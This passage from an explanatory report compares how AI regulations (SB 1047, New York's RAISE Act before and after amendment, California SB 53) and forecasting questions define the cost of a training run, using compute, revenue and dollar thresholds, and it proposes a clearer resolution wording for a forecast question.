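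Counting costs differently would have changed which developers were covered. Cottier and colleagues found that the amortized cost is, on average, half the rental cost. If that holds here, the amortized cost would be around $50 million at the lower prices, and a developer could have doubled the size of the run before reaching $100 million. A cluster able to finish the run in three months has about 22,500 chips and costs $900 million. Counting the cluster's price would have made the dollar test pointless, because any developer that met the test of 10²⁶ operations would almost certainly have met the dollar test too.

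Over time, the dollar test would have become the harder one to meet. With performance per dollar improving 38% to 49% a year, $100 million would pay for five to seven times as much computation in 2030 as in 2025. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the number of operations, but the bill fixed the $100 million and let it rise only with inflation, so the agency could not have extended the law to cheaper models, however capable. For fine-tuned versions of covered models, the bill set the limits at 3 × 10²⁵ operations and $10 million. At Grok 4's rates, that many operations would have cost about $29 million, so the dollar test would have made no difference to fine-tuned versions for about three years.

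The first version of New York's RAISE Act defined the cost it counted more precisely than SB 1047 did. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) defines "compute cost" as the cost of the computing used in "the final training run", at average published cloud prices in the United States at the start of training. The word "final" excludes experiments and failed runs. "Published" suggests advertised prices, which for the H100 in October 2026 were 29% above transaction prices. SB 1047's "market prices" could have meant either advertised or transaction prices.

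Under that version, a frontier model was one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million. A model distilled from one, meaning a smaller model trained on the larger one or its answers, qualified at $5 million. The act placed its duties on "large developers", which had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total compute costs on frontier models. A company that had trained a full frontier model had already exceeded that total with a single run, so the total mattered only for a company whose frontier models were all distilled. Such a company would have needed 17 models at $6 million each to count as a large developer.

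Limiting the count to final runs makes a large difference for companies like MiniMax and Z.ai, which each spent more than $100 million on R&D computing in a year but less than a quarter of that on final runs. If New York had counted development cost, both companies would have exceeded the dollar threshold, although they might still have been exempt under the threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed this version on December 19, 2025, but National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains that she and the legislature had already agreed to replace its cost thresholds. The replacement bill became law on March 27, 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* (2026), and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The bill's text on the New York State Senate site repeals the earlier article and contains no training-cost test. AGORA's entry still labels the repealed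 wording "enacted", so anyone who takes the definition from there will get a cost threshold that no longer has legal force.

In the new version, a frontier model is one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* points out that the revenue test narrows the group of companies with the heaviest duties.

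California had enacted the same definitions in September 2025 in SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces. An earlier draft set the revenue threshold at $100 million, and the California State Assembly's analysis lists the increase to $500 million among the changes made in response to opponents. Bills have therefore used $100 million as a threshold for the rental cost of training (SB 1047), a developer's total for final runs (New York's first version), and a company's yearly revenue (a draft of SB 53).

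Dropping the cost test removes the uncertainty about chip prices but changes which companies the law covers. A start-up with little revenue and a $500 million training run would have had to meet all of SB 1047's requirements. Under SB 53 it has to publish basic information about its model and report serious safety incidents, but only large developers also have to publish a safety framework. Because the threshold is a fixed number of operations, the law will cover cheaper runs each year. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP that cost about $100 million in 2025 would cost $13 million to $20 million in 2030.

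The definitions may change again, because California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update them. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can check. A rental-cost test works reasonably well for developers but badly for outsiders, who rarely know how many chip-hours a run took.

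### Wording a forecasting question

Forecasting sites face the same problem as lawmakers because someone eventually has to resolve each question. On Metaculus' *What will the most expensive AI training run be*, the question for one year resolved at $178 million. Epoch AI's list of amortized costs has no figure close to that, so the answer probably came from a different way of counting costs.

Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, hosted the question *How many billion dollar AI training runs will occur in 2024?* The cost of a run could include hardware, electricity, staff, data and more, provided these were "new expenditures" for the model. Under that rule, the full price of a new cluster could count towards the first model trained on it, and none of it towards the next. GPT-4.5 would count as a billion-dollar run based on the price of its hardware, but not based on Epoch AI's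 central estimate for the run itself. Commenters asked whether experiments and salaries counted, and whether a failed run followed by a restart would be one run or two.

A forecast question needs to specify both what it counts and how to calculate its value. *$100B AI training cluster before 2029?* requires only "reasonable depreciation". Suppose an owner spends $117 billion over two years, in the proportions of Epoch AI's one-gigawatt site. If the hardware loses value evenly over six years, the cluster is worth about $104 billion when complete. If it follows the steeper depreciation curve of Cottier and colleagues, the cluster is worth $96 billion. Both methods are reasonable, but only the first puts the cluster above $100 billion.

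Manifold's *Will any frontier-class model training run be announced with >$1B total compute*, due to close at the end of 2026, is a good candidate for rewriting. It resolves yes if a single run's "total compute cost" exceeds $1 billion, based on a developer's own statement, a calculation by Epoch AI from FLOP and market rental prices, or a credible estimate in a research paper. A developer might state almost any sum, the calculation would give a rental cost, and a paper might give an amortized cost half as large. A run with a rental cost of $1.4 billion could therefore exceed the threshold by Epoch AI's calculation but fall short by a paper's estimate of $700 million.

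A version for the following year could read:

> Will any AI model published by December 31, 2027, have a value of at least $1 billion in the "Training compute cost (2023 USD)" field of Epoch AI's model database at noon UTC on June 30, 2028? This field covers the share of the hardware's price used up in training, plus energy. Cluster prices, company spending and statements by developers do not count. If no model has such a value, the question resolves no, even if the reason is that the field is blank. If Epoch AI has removed the field or changed its definition, the question is void.

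The description of the field follows Epoch AI's documentation. The new wording is more certain but somewhat less relevant. Only 225 of the database's 3,731 models have a value in the field, so forecasters would partly be predicting whether Epoch AI will publish an estimate.

The database has training computation for 1,429 models, so a question in FLOP is more likely to resolve on evidence. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asks whether anyone will train a model with at least 10²⁷ FLOP before June 1, 2027, and resolves the question using developers' statements or Epoch AI's estimates. At Grok 4's cost per operation, a run of that size would cost $1 billion. Almost two years of further chip progress might roughly halve that cost, so a model could pass RAND's threshold and cost less than $1 billion.
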